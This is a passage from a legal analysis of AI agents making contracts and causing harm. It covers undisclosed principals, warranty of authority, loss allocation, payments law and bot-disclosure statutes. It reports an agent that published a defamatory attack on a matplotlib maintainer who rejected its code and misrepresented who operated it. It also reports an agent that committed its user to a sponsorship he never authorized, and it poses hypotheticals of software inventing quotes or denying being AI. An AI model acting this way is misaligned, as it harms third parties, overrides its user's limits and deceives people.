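Under the pseudonym view, Maya therefore loses the protection that § 2.06 would give her at $26,000 and has to rely on the law of mistake. The view also makes hiding riskier if she has a reason to hide. Booth used his own name, so he could stay silent without deceiving anybody about who he was. If Maya uses a made-up name with a caterer who has refused to serve her, she is giving a false identity to get a contract she couldn't have got under her own name. That looks much more like Wallis than like Kelly Asphalt, and the caterer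 should be able to cancel even if she never asked whom the booking was for.

If Maya has no such history, the caterer seems to have lost nothing, because she wanted a customer who would pay and she has one. She evidently didn't check Alex's credit, which weakens any objection that she would have checked Maya's. Her position is different if the software invented convincing evidence of Alex's past, such as a professional profile, references or photographs of earlier parties, because she might have relied on it when she gave "Alex" credit.

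Whichever view a court takes, the caterer needs to find Maya. Under agency law, the caterer had a second defendant in case she couldn't find Maya, and the pseudonym view doesn't replace that defendant.

### The persona that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, software developer Scott Shambaugh had to deal with a persona whose owner nobody could name. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. AI tools had produced a surge of poor contributions, so the project required a human who could show that they understood any new code, according to a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

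An account called crabby-rathbun, using the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*). The account seemed to run on OpenClaw, a program that people can install on their own computers to operate AI agents.

To investigate, Shambaugh had the attack, which was about 1,100 words long, and a public record of the account's activity on GitHub, the site where developers share code. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which he wrote before anyone had claimed the software, shows that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in. This was good evidence that a machine was at work, but it did not identify the machine's owner. He called the agent "untraceable" and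 asked its owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove ownership by posting a verification code on one of the agent's accounts.

He could not learn who the operator was from the software either. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but it also identified itself as that operator. A human go-between in a lawsuit would have to say under oath who hired them, but a language model's account of who operates it may be plausible text with no basis in fact.

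The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. According to a later post on The Shamblog, the software ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they usually answered the software's reports with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

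Very little of this can be verified. The operator could post to the agent's blog, which suggests they controlled it, but there are no public logs of what they told the software. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the software had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it while posing as an AI. He found a few clues to the operator's location and background but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The public still doesn't know the operator's name.

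The rules on undisclosed principals apply to contracts, so they don't decide who is responsible for a possible libel like this one, but identifying the operator is the same problem. Shambaugh might have learned more by going to court. In the United States, a claimant can often sue an unnamed defendant and then ask a judge to order companies to hand over account records. The company that hosted the machine, the companies that sold access to the models and GitHub may each hold an email address, a payment card or an IP address. A lawsuit takes time and money, though, and a careful operator could have given all of them false details.

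Maya would be much easier to find. She uses a consumer product with her own account and a saved card, so her provider knows who she is. The caterer also needs a delivery address, and someone has to be there to receive the food. Most contracts reveal a hidden buyer sooner or later, but that may be too late for a caterer who has already turned away other work if "Alex" cancels the day before and stops answering. Sellers of digital goods and services have less protection because they may never learn where their customer is, so they would be sensible to take payment before they deliver.

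## Who pays when the software oversteps

Suppose a court finds that the $2,600 email does not bind Maya, perhaps because it came from an address at her provider and nothing she did suggested that her software could agree to a price. The caterer turned away another client to keep the date free, and now has no contract. If a human assistant had made the promise, the caterer could sue the assistant.

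### An agent's promise of authority

That remedy goes back to an English case of 1857, in which a land agent agreed to a longer lease than his principal had authorized. According to isurv's *Collen v Wright*, the would-be tenant recovered his loss from the agent, who had impliedly warranted that he had authority. Much like the software, the land agent made the right kind of deal on terms his principal had not allowed.

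An agent who honestly but wrongly believes it has authority also has to pay. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors kept acting in a lawsuit without knowing that their authority had ended when their client lost his mental capacity. The Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's costs personally. A later judge, quoted in 33 Bedford Row's *Solicitor issuing claim without authority (Collatory Case)*, explained the order as a remedy for breach of an implied warranty. *An Unwarranted Approach* (Warents, 2025) criticizes recent judges for deciding such costs applications as if they were warranty claims, but that dispute over litigation costs does not affect the rule for contracts.

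The American version is § 6.10 of the Restatement. An agent who claims to contract for someone else, but has no power to bind them, owes the third party damages that include the benefit it expected from the contract. If the caterer can hold Maya to the deal through apparent authority, the caterer has no claim against the agent, because the agent had the power to bind Maya. The caterer also has no claim if Maya ratifies the deal, if the caterer knew that the agent lacked authority, or if the agent gave notice that it was not promising it had authority. English law has a similar exception for disclaimers, according to the Law Society Gazette, and also requires the third party to have relied on the promise of authority.

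In *P&P Property Ltd v Owen White & Catlin LLP*, as reported by Estates Gazette, a fraudster posed as the owner of a London house and hired solicitors to sell it. The Court of Appeal held that the solicitors, by signing for the seller, had warranted that the real owner had authorized them, not just that they had a client. But the buyer lost on this claim because he had not relied on that warranty. He had gone ahead because his own solicitor believed that the other firm had checked the client's identity. The estate agents had given no warranty, because their memorandum of sale only repeated details the fraudster had given them. A caterer who never wondered whether "Maya's AI assistant" had authority might also have trouble proving reliance, although most people who accept a booking from an assistant take its authority for granted.

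A program has no money to pay a warranty claim. Even against a human, such a claim may be "cold comfort", as Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* puts it, because an assistant who owes $900 may not have it.

### What the caterer has lost

If the job disappears before the caterer spends anything, she loses her whole expected profit of $900. She loses more if she has already bought food, and less if she can fill the date.

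| What happens | Who owes the caterer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Maya is bound and cancels before the caterer spends anything | Maya | $2,600 − $1,700 = $900 |
| Maya is bound and cancels after the caterer has spent $400 on food she can't reuse | Maya | $2,600 − $1,300 = $1,300 |
| Maya is bound and cancels, and the caterer fills the date with a job that earns her $400 | Maya | $900 − $400 = $500 |
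| Maya is not bound, and a human assistant made the promise | The assistant | $900 |
| Maya is not bound, and software made the promise | Nobody, under the law of warranty | $0 |

The assistant owes the caterer $900, the profit she would have earned on an enforceable contract at $2,600. A warranty claim puts her where she would have been if the promise of authority had been true, so her damages aren't limited to the $300 she would have earned at Maya's real limit.

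A court could also measure her loss by what she gave up in reliance on the email. If she turned away a client who would have earned her $500, her loss would be $500. Under § 179 of the German Civil Code, an agent who didn't know that it lacked authority owes only the third party's reliance loss, and never more than the contract was worth.

### Four places to put the loss

Rasmusen observes that when an agent makes a mistake, the principal, the agent or the third party must bear the loss. A software agent cannot pay, so the loss must fall on the user or the third party unless the law shifts it to the provider or an insurer.

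A dispute from early 2026 shows what can happen when nobody knows who must pay for an AI agent's promises. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts it from a New York Times report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and promised that Heyneman would buy a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organizers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

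The case for making the user pay is that the user chose to delegate, decided how closely to supervise and would have enjoyed the benefits. The user is also usually the easiest person for the caterer to find. But if Maya had to pay $900 in place of the missing agent, she would owe the same amount as if she had broken a binding contract, and her $2,000 limit would have achieved nothing. The reliance measure avoids this. Suppose the software had promised $26,000 for the same lunch and the caterer had believed it. The caterer's lost profit would be $24,300, but she would still have given up only the $500 job. Making Maya pay $500 would compensate the caterer for turning away that job without giving her the benefit of a price Maya never authorized.

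The provider has the best chance of preventing the mistake. It can add a spending check or a confirmation step once and protect millions of users, and it can spread the cost of the remaining errors over their subscriptions. But a provider that paid for every unauthorized deal would probably interrupt users far more often, and it would raise prices for careful users to cover careless ones. It would also need some defense against users who regret a purchase and then claim to have set a lower limit, though it should be able to identify most of them from the logs it holds. Some AI agents have no such provider, because their users assemble them from free software.

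Insurance would pay the caterer without a long inquiry into fault. A $900 dispute could easily cost an insurer more to investigate than to pay. Yao notes that the insurer HSB announced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. In the abstract on Marginal Revolution, Rajagopalan proposes financial responsibility rules for AI agents, modeled on those for ships, aircraft and motor carriers, along with registration and a way to suspend an agent. These rules could help most when nobody can identify the operator. But uninsured operators are also the most likely to ignore a registration rule, and a user or provider with full cover has less reason to be careful.

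When the agent can't pay, agency law by default leaves the loss with the caterer. This makes sense if she could easily have avoided it. In *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, Rasmusen (2001) treats the third party's ability to check the agent's authority as one reason to leave the loss from a mistaken contract with the third party. A caterer who sees "Maya's AI assistant" can text Maya or ask for a deposit before she turns away other customers. If the signature is only "Maya", she doesn't know there is anything to check, so she has no easy way to avoid the loss.

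The fairest arrangement is probably for the user to compensate the caterer for its reliance loss, then recover that amount from the provider if the software broke a clear instruction. The caterer would deal only with the user, and the provider would eventually pay for the errors it could have prevented. But no court or legislature has adopted this as a general rule, and it would work only if the user could actually recover from the provider.

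### When the software harms someone outside a contract

Software can also injure people who never agreed to deal with it, as when the persona MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh online. If a human employee defames someone on the job, the employer is liable even if it did nothing wrong. Section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement applies that rule to employees whose employer controls, or has the right to control, how they work. An act falls outside the job only if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve "any purpose of the employer".

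Under that wording, an operator who treated software as an employee would be liable for almost everything it did, because a program has no private life to draw it away from its work, as a grudge or a love affair sometimes does to a person. The MJ Rathbun attack looks like revenge, but it also followed from the agent's job, which included contributing code and blogging about that work.

Under Section 7.08, a principal is also liable for an agent who is not an employee when the agent uses its apparent authority to commit a wrong such as fraud, misrepresentation or defamation in dealing with a third party. The older English authority is the House of Lords' *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith, & Co* (1912), in which a solicitor's clerk obtained control of a client's property and embezzled it. The solicitor had to compensate the client although he had gained nothing from the fraud.

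Both sections apply when the agent has committed a tort, which a program can't do because it owes nobody a duty of care. To use them, a judge would have to ask whether a person who wrote the same words would have been liable. Without that step, Shambaugh would have to prove that the operator was personally at fault. He would have some evidence, since the operator said they had not read the attack before it went online, and letting a program publish about named people without review looks careless. Section 7.05 makes principals liable for carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent, and general negligence law can make someone liable for carelessly setting a tool to work.

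False statements that cause only financial loss are harder to sue over. According to Yao, a claim for negligent misrepresentation requires that the defendant carelessly supplied false information in the course of business for others to rely on, and that the claimant justifiably relied on it and lost money. The claim over Air Canada's chatbot met those requirements. A claim over a software-written reference for Maya's former nanny may not, because Maya isn't in the business of supplying references. The caterer has a better case if the software told her that Maya had approved $2,600, because Maya had a financial interest in the booking. The caterer would still need to show that Maya was careless.

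Product liability is the usual basis for suing the company that made the software. An injured person can argue that the design was defective because a reasonable alternative, such as a confirmation step, would have prevented the harm. These claims work best for physical injuries. American courts generally don't allow them for purely financial losses, so the caterer is unlikely to recover her $900 this way.

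California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. It doesn't specify how multiple defendants should share the loss.

### Yao's scheme for dividing the fault

Yao tries to supply that missing rule. The scheme draws on Michael Bratman's philosophy of shared planning, in which people act together when their plans are compatible and each adjusts to what the other does, though Yao doesn't claim that software really shares plans with its user. A court can read the log of their exchanges and find where the software did something the user had not agreed to.

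A court would classify the particular step that caused the harm. It would ask whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of subgoals in the log connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the software's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk line without confirmation. The classification then points to existing law:

| What the log shows | Closest existing rule | Who is likely to pay |
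|---|---|---|
| The user controlled each step | Ordinary law on defective products and warnings | The user, or the maker of a defective tool |
| The user set the goal and the software chose the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, if nothing restrained risky means |
| The software gave advice and a person followed it | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | Either or both, depending on what warnings the person saw |
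| The software substituted a goal of its own | An employee who abandons the job | The developer |

Yao puts the Davos sponsorship in the second row. Heyneman wanted to get into Davos, and the software chose sponsorship as the means. A general request for meetings should not authorize a five-figure payment, so the developer may be liable if it provided no spending cap or confirmation step. Maya's case belongs there too, except that she stated a limit. If she had knowingly switched on an automatic mode, Yao would let a court reduce her claim because of her carelessness, but would not treat the setting as permission for anything the software might do.

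The scheme also sets a standard for developers. Their software should ask before high-risk acts, show how uncertain its advice is, check now and then that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If the company in charge of the records loses them, a court could assume that they would have hurt the company's case. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise avoid liability by recording less.

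The comparison with contractors is weaker. Someone who hires an independent contractor generally isn't liable for the contractor's torts, partly because the injured person can sue the contractor. Yao has to put the developer in the contractor's place, which needs its own justification. Also, the Davos dispute was about a contract, and a contractor with apparent authority can bind its client to a contract even if the client has no control over its methods.

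The comparison with an employee who abandons the job has a similar difficulty. An employer escapes liability because the employee was pursuing their own interests, and software has no interests of its own to pursue. Yao's result may still be right when a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm, a scenario Yao bases on lawsuits against Character Technologies. But it would be right because the company could have built the product more safely, which a court can find without treating the chatbot as an errant employee. Yao also acknowledges that the scheme identifies who should be liable without ensuring that they can pay, and that nobody has yet tested it against decided cases.

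### What the provider owes its user

Maya's best claim would be that her software provider is legally her agent. Under § 8.09, an agent must act only within its actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. If that duty applied, the $2,600 promise would be a breach. If Maya were bound by the promise, cancelled and paid the caterer $900, she could ask the provider for that amount. If she went ahead with the lunch instead, she would have spent $600 more than she wanted, but she might recover less because she also got the food.

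The provider would also owe Maya loyalty. Under § 8.02, it could not accept a material benefit from a caterer for sending her booking there unless she consented. Section 8.06 requires more for consent than a click on a long agreement. The agent must act in good faith and disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgment, so a vague line about "commercial partners" should not be enough.

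It is uncertain whether any provider owes these duties. Stern and Greenwood think a court would look at how the customer configured the software and what the terms say. They have seen terms that accept an agency relationship, which can clarify who is responsible and attract customers who want a loyal assistant. Other companies may prefer to call themselves independent contractors, but that label doesn't rule out agency, since a real estate broker is often both.

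If a court treated the provider as Maya's agent, that might also fill the gap in the law of warranty, because the provider can be sued and has money. The caterer could argue that the provider had promised her that its software had authority. Her argument would be strongest if the email came from the provider's own domain and said that it was booking for Maya. The provider would reply that, like the estate agents in the London fraud, it had only passed on somebody else's details. It could also state in each email that it gave no warranty, which § 6.10 allows.

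Providers mostly try to avoid these risks through their terms. The Future of Privacy Forum describes terms that disclaim responsibility for transactions between users and merchants, but warns that a court might find a clause unconscionable if it places all responsibility on the user. Suppose Maya's terms capped the provider's liability at $100. Even if she proved a breach, she would be $800 short. The cap would not bind the caterer, who never agreed to it, but the caterer would need her own claim against the provider.

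European consumers may get firmer rights under the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 and which is not yet law. According to Chargeflow (2026), the Act's article on contracts made by AI agents would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control the software, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

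The American case that comes closest to treating a software company as its customers' agent is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. He says they all rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

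Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on that basis. If Mobley's allegations were true, employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, deciding whom to reject. Lin contrasted Workday with the makers of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to filter out older workers, or an email program that delivers the rejections. Those companies are not agents, because their products take no part in the decision.

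Lin worried about a gap much like the caterer's. She asked about a vendor that secretly built its tool to reject everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, because they would not have known what the tool was doing. Unless the vendor was liable as an agent, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The case grew in May 2025, when Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, as Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action* (2025) reports. In March 2026 she held that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its tools don't use or identify protected characteristics such as race and age. In June Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law. Maatman, Brown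 and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026) that Workday's liability there rests on its own conduct on the employers' behalf, whether or not the employers are liable. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

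The 2024 ruling helps Maya in one respect. Her software picks a caterer and negotiates the price, so it is much more like Workday's than like a spreadsheet, and a court could say that she had delegated a real task to the company that runs it. But Lin was interpreting the word "agent" in statutes that she had to read broadly, and she asked what function the employers had delegated. The Restatement requires consent and control. Lin even relied on the absence of any allegation that customers tightly controlled Workday, an absence that would count against agency at common law. She also didn't need to decide whether Workday owed its customers loyalty. So the decision shows that a vendor can't avoid responsibility just because software did the work, but it doesn't make Maya's provider her fiduciary.

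### A bank card in the software's hands

If the software has already paid from Maya's bank account, she may first complain to her bank. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers against unauthorized transfers. If a thief takes Maya's debit card and she reports it within two business days, she loses at most $50.

Consumers have much weaker protection if they gave someone else their card. Section 1005.2(m) of Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer as one that somebody other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. But it excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device", until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorized. An access device can be a card, a code or another means of reaching the account, according to the Consumer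 Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. The official commentary applies the exclusion even when the person exceeds the authority given. A parent who lends a teenager a debit card for $20 of groceries therefore bears the loss if the teenager spends $200.

Software is not a "person" under the regulation, but that is unlikely to help Maya. Either she started the transfer herself, with the software as her instrument, or the provider started it with the card she gave it. In both cases, the bank can argue that the payment was not unauthorized. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) likewise warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), by contrast, warns that banks may end up paying for AI agents' errors. It points out that Regulation E also covers "incorrect" transfers, but a bank that sent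 exactly the amount it was told to send has a good argument that the transfer was correct.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) contends that the regulation as written would leave consumers without dispute rights over such purchases, wherever the mistake occurred. This is slightly overstated, because Maya could still complain if the bank itself sent the wrong amount. She can also stop further losses by telling the bank that the provider's access has ended, but telling only the software to stop would not be enough. A payment through ChatGPT Wallet is less of a problem because the user approves the merchant and the total before the money moves.

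Credit card rules are different: a charge isn't unauthorized if the person who made it had apparent authority. Card networks also promise customers more than the law requires, including zero liability for unauthorized transactions and a right to chargebacks. But an AI agent could choose a cheaper payment method that offers neither, such as a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold a steady value). According to Chargeflow, Visa placed new duties on agent platforms in October 2026 but created no separate dispute rules for what their software buys.

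In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association found that federal regulators and most states had issued nothing specific on payments by AI agents, and it suggested that the industry write private network rules instead. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had asked in August 2025, in a proposal about access to financial data, who may act as a consumer's "representative". The Center for Data Innovation wants the Bureau to clarify that consumers who authorize an AI agent don't give up all their rights to dispute errors.

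Even a refund from the bank would not end Maya's dispute with the caterer. Regulation E determines whether the bank or its customer bears the loss from a bad transfer. If the contract binds Maya, the caterer can still sue her for the $900.

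## What bot-disclosure statutes require

Bot-disclosure statutes require someone to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, which they may not realize when software signs an email "Maya" or "Alex". At common law, failing to disclose this rarely matters by itself, because silence seldom counts as a misrepresentation. California's statute has been in force since July 2019, and the European Union's has applied since 2 August 2026.

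A caterer who gets a message from a customer's AI agent might want to know that software wrote it, whom the software is writing for, and whether it may agree to a price. The signature "Maya's AI assistant" tells her only the first two. A statute that requires only one of these disclosures may leave out the one she needs.

### California's double test of intent

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the person using the bot also aims to deceive the other person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Someone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

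Maya would rarely meet both parts of this test. Suppose she tells her software, "Sign as me, and don't let on that you're an AI." She intends to mislead the caterer about who is writing, but the message, an offer to pay for a lunch, is genuine. If she adds, "Tell her we have another quote for $1,500," when there is no such quote, she also intends to deceive the caterer about the content, and section 17941 applies. If the email came from "Maya's AI assistant", she would not be liable under the section even with the invented quote, and the caterer would have to rely on the law of fraud.

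DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) notes that intent of this kind may often be hard to prove. With AI agents, there may be no such intent. If the software makes up the rival quote without being told to, Maya intends no deception, and the software has no intent that a court could attribute to her. The statute suits people who set up bots to deceive better than it suits AI agents, which can mislead strangers without anyone planning it.

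Maya's mailbox may not be a bot in any case. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* counts an automated online account as a bot only if "all or substantially all" of its activity is not "the result of a person". If Maya's account sent 300 emails last month and her software wrote 40 of them, the software's share was about 13%, far short of substantially all. But an address that only the software uses, such as the one for "Alex", could qualify from its first email. Because the definition applies to the account as a whole, Maya's account would still not be a bot if the same program sent the same message from it.

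ABTL (2019), a publication for business trial lawyers, pointed out that courts would have to work out what "substantially all" and "the result of a person" mean. Maya could argue that every email from "Alex" is the result of a person because she gave the instructions. Under that reading, almost no account would count as a bot, since somebody sets up every bot. The section also doesn't specify a period for counting messages. If Maya stopped answering her own email in June and left it all to the software, her account might meet the definition of a bot by the end of the summer.

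Section 17940 also limits "online" to what appears on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. A post on a social network clearly qualifies, but a private email may not. Anyone can sign up for the web application that delivers the email, but the email itself appears only in the caterer's inbox.

The statute names no penalty of its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2018) analysis of the bill described the remedies under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices and restore money or property acquired through them. Public prosecutors can sue and seek civil penalties. Private claimants must meet standing rules. A buyer tricked by a seller's bot might get a refund this way. The caterer probably wouldn't get anything, because she lost an expected profit, not money that Maya took from her, and a private person booking one lunch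 would hardly count as a business practice.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed most of these obstacles. It did not include an intent test. Its definition of "bot" would have covered applications as well as accounts, if a reasonable person could believe the bot was human and substantially all of its output came from generative AI. Anyone who used such a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot in its first message, answered truthfully when asked what it was, and did not try to mislead people about what it was. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

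AB 410 would have made Maya responsible for labeling the email, even though it came from her personal mailbox. An earlier version of the bill imposed the duties on the bot itself. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, amendments moved them to the person using the bot, which gave prosecutors someone to sue. The amended bill still didn't require "Alex" to name Maya.

The Assembly passed the bill. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a Senate committee then placed it on the suspense file, where bills wait for a decision on their cost, and held it there on 29 August 2025. California therefore kept the double test of intent.

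### Statutes written for businesses' chatbots

Other states have dropped the intent test but mostly protect consumers. As DLA Piper summarizes it, Maine's law covers any person who uses a bot "to engage in trade or commerce with a consumer", if the consumer might take the bot for a human. Nobody has to prove that the bot misled or harmed anyone. "Any person" could include Maya, but the caterer isn't a consumer when she sells lunches, so Maya's software doesn't have to tell her it's a bot. If the caterer used a chatbot to take Maya's booking, the caterer would have to disclose it.

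Under Utah's general rule, a seller who uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the consumer asks, unless the seller has already done so clearly. State-regulated professionals who use generative AI in high-risk dealings with the people they serve must disclose it prominently at the start. Maya is neither a seller nor a regulated professional here, so if the caterer asks, "Is this Maya herself?", Utah's statute does not require the software to disclose that it is AI.

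New Jersey's law may reach further. According to DLA Piper's summary, it covers any person who uses a bot to communicate with "a person" about the sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate, and requires disclosure at the start. That wording could include software that buys a used car from a dealer for a private customer, but DLA Piper reads all these laws as covering only chatbots' dealings with consumers. It is also unclear whether the law would cover Maya's case, because catering is a service. New Jersey's Consumer Fraud Act counts services offered to the public as merchandise, and a court might use the same definition here.

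The Federal Trade Commission Act can require a business to disclose a chatbot even when no bot-disclosure statute applies, but only if the chatbot's presence is unexpected and likely to affect a consumer's choices. State laws against deceptive commercial practices work similarly.

Protecting consumers first makes some sense, since a company's chatbot may talk to thousands of people who know much less about it than the company does. This reason is weaker when the business is small. A caterer who works alone may know less about AI agents than Maya does, yet the law entitles the caterer to less information because she is the seller.

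### When the software telephones

Suppose Maya's software phones the caterer instead. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a federal law against nuisance calls, restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that this term includes AI-generated voices. Except in emergencies and certain exempt cases, a caller needs prior consent to use such a voice when calling a mobile phone or a home line. Someone who receives such a call without consenting can sue for $500, and a court can triple that amount if the caller broke the rule willfully or knowingly.

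Many small caterers take bookings on a mobile phone. A caterer who advertises her number has arguably agreed to calls about bookings, but it is less clear that she has agreed to hear an artificial voice. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of this statute, so a judge could decide that software that can hold a conversation is different from the recorded sales pitches of 1991.

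The rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin by stating who is responsible for the call, but they do not expressly require it to say that the voice is artificial. Under California's statute, by contrast, a person avoids liability by disclosing the bot and need not identify its user. When Google's Duplex called the hair salon in 2018, it did not say that it was a bot or name its client.

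### The European duty on providers

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty covers people acting for a business, such as a caterer, as well as consumers. A provider outside the EU must also comply if people use the system's output in the EU. American software that books a caterer in Lisbon may therefore fall under the Act, although incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not be enough by itself.

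Paragraph 31 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) applies this duty to AI agents, such as software that makes bookings, manages correspondence and negotiates contracts. Providers must design such software to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Often a provider can't know in advance whether its software will come into contact with a human. In that case, it must design and instruct the software to disclose itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

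The name "Maya's AI assistant" meets both requirements of paragraph 31 because it identifies the user and discloses the AI. "Maya" identifies the user but conceals the AI, and "Alex" fails both requirements. A provider that followed the guidelines therefore could not offer software that booked a caterer as "Alex" while keeping Maya hidden. Merchants have long been free to use human go-betweens in this way, but under the guidelines people who use software would lose that freedom.

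The disclosure can be an AI label at the top of an email, as in the example in paragraph 36. A signature at the foot of a four-line email would probably also work, because the caterer could hardly miss it, but she might never reach the end of a long one. "Maya's assistant" would not be enough, because the Commission regards a generic reference to an "assistant" as ambiguous. A notice in the provider's terms of service would not be enough either. The Commission also mentions credentials that would let a recipient verify an agent's identity, for example through a digital identity wallet.

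The software must also disclose that it is a bot when someone asks what it is. If the caterer writes, "Is this Maya herself?" and the software replies, "Yes, it's me," the provider has breached its duty to disclose, whether or not the answer is a misrepresentation under contract law.

A provider doesn't have to disclose what is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission limits this exception to cases in which there is "almost no doubt left". People who know that AI agents exist may still not recognize one, so the caterer's general awareness would not excuse a lack of disclosure in an email signed "Maya". The duty does not apply if the caterer's own software handles the exchange and no human is meant to see what Maya's software writes.

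Article 50(2) separately requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that other software can detect, and to make the means of detection available. Providers of systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A recipient could then check a suspicious email for a mark, but an invisible mark doesn't satisfy Article 50(1), because recipients would check for it only if they were already suspicious.

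### Messages that a person reviews and sends

Under the guidelines, a provider doesn't have to disclose AI outputs that humans have "properly reviewed and sent" as the main people in the conversation. It is not enough that a human could step in. So if Maya reads her software's draft and sends it herself, the email can go out under her name without a label, but it needs one if the software sends it automatically.

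This exception fits agency law well. If Maya has read the $2,600 price and pressed "send", she has agreed to it, and the caterer has little need to know whether software wrote the message. The label is still required when the software may have sent a promise that its user never saw.

The guidelines are less clear about what a proper review involves. In June, the German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) asked in its comments on a draft, *Stellungnahme Nr. 40/2026* (2026), what should happen when a person only selects replies that AI has suggested, or monitors them and steps in if necessary. The final version makes clear that being able to step in is not enough. A user who approves twenty drafts in a minute has hardly reviewed them, but the guidelines do not specify how carefully the person must read.

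Another part of Article 50 offers a possible model. It exempts published text on matters of public interest from labeling if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the reviewer must deliberately examine the substance, and checking the spelling doesn't count. Expecting professional judgment from someone booking a lunch would be excessive, but Maya should at least have looked at the price and the date.

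### Private users and people who build their own agents

Maya owes the caterer no disclosure under Article 50. The Act places separate duties on deployers, the people and organizations that use AI systems under their own authority, but does not count anyone whose use is purely personal as a deployer. If Maya had ordered the lunch for her business, Article 50(1) would still have placed the duty to disclose on her provider. A deployer's duties under Article 50 cover other matters, such as labeling deepfakes.

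Under the guidelines, providers should keep people informed throughout the life of the product, whoever uses it, so a label that Maya can turn off with one click probably doesn't satisfy Article 50(1). It is less clear what the provider should do if she tells the software to sign only her name. In the safest design, the software would refuse that instruction for emails it sends on its own and offer to show her the draft instead.

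People who assemble an agent from free software are harder to classify. The exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, and a provider can be an individual who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name. A hobbyist might therefore be both a provider and a private user, although someone who only supplies a component is not a provider. If the anonymous operator behind MJ Rathbun had been a provider in the EU, paragraph 31 would have required the software to disclose whom it was acting for, the information Scott Shambaugh most needed. But an operator who wants to stay anonymous is likely to ignore the rule.

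### How firm the European rule is

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would be formally adopted and start to apply only once all the translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, offers versions in every official EU language except Romanian. It describes the guidelines as adopted but gives no date for formal adoption. Regardless of the guidelines' status, providers have had to comply with Article 50(1) since 2 August.

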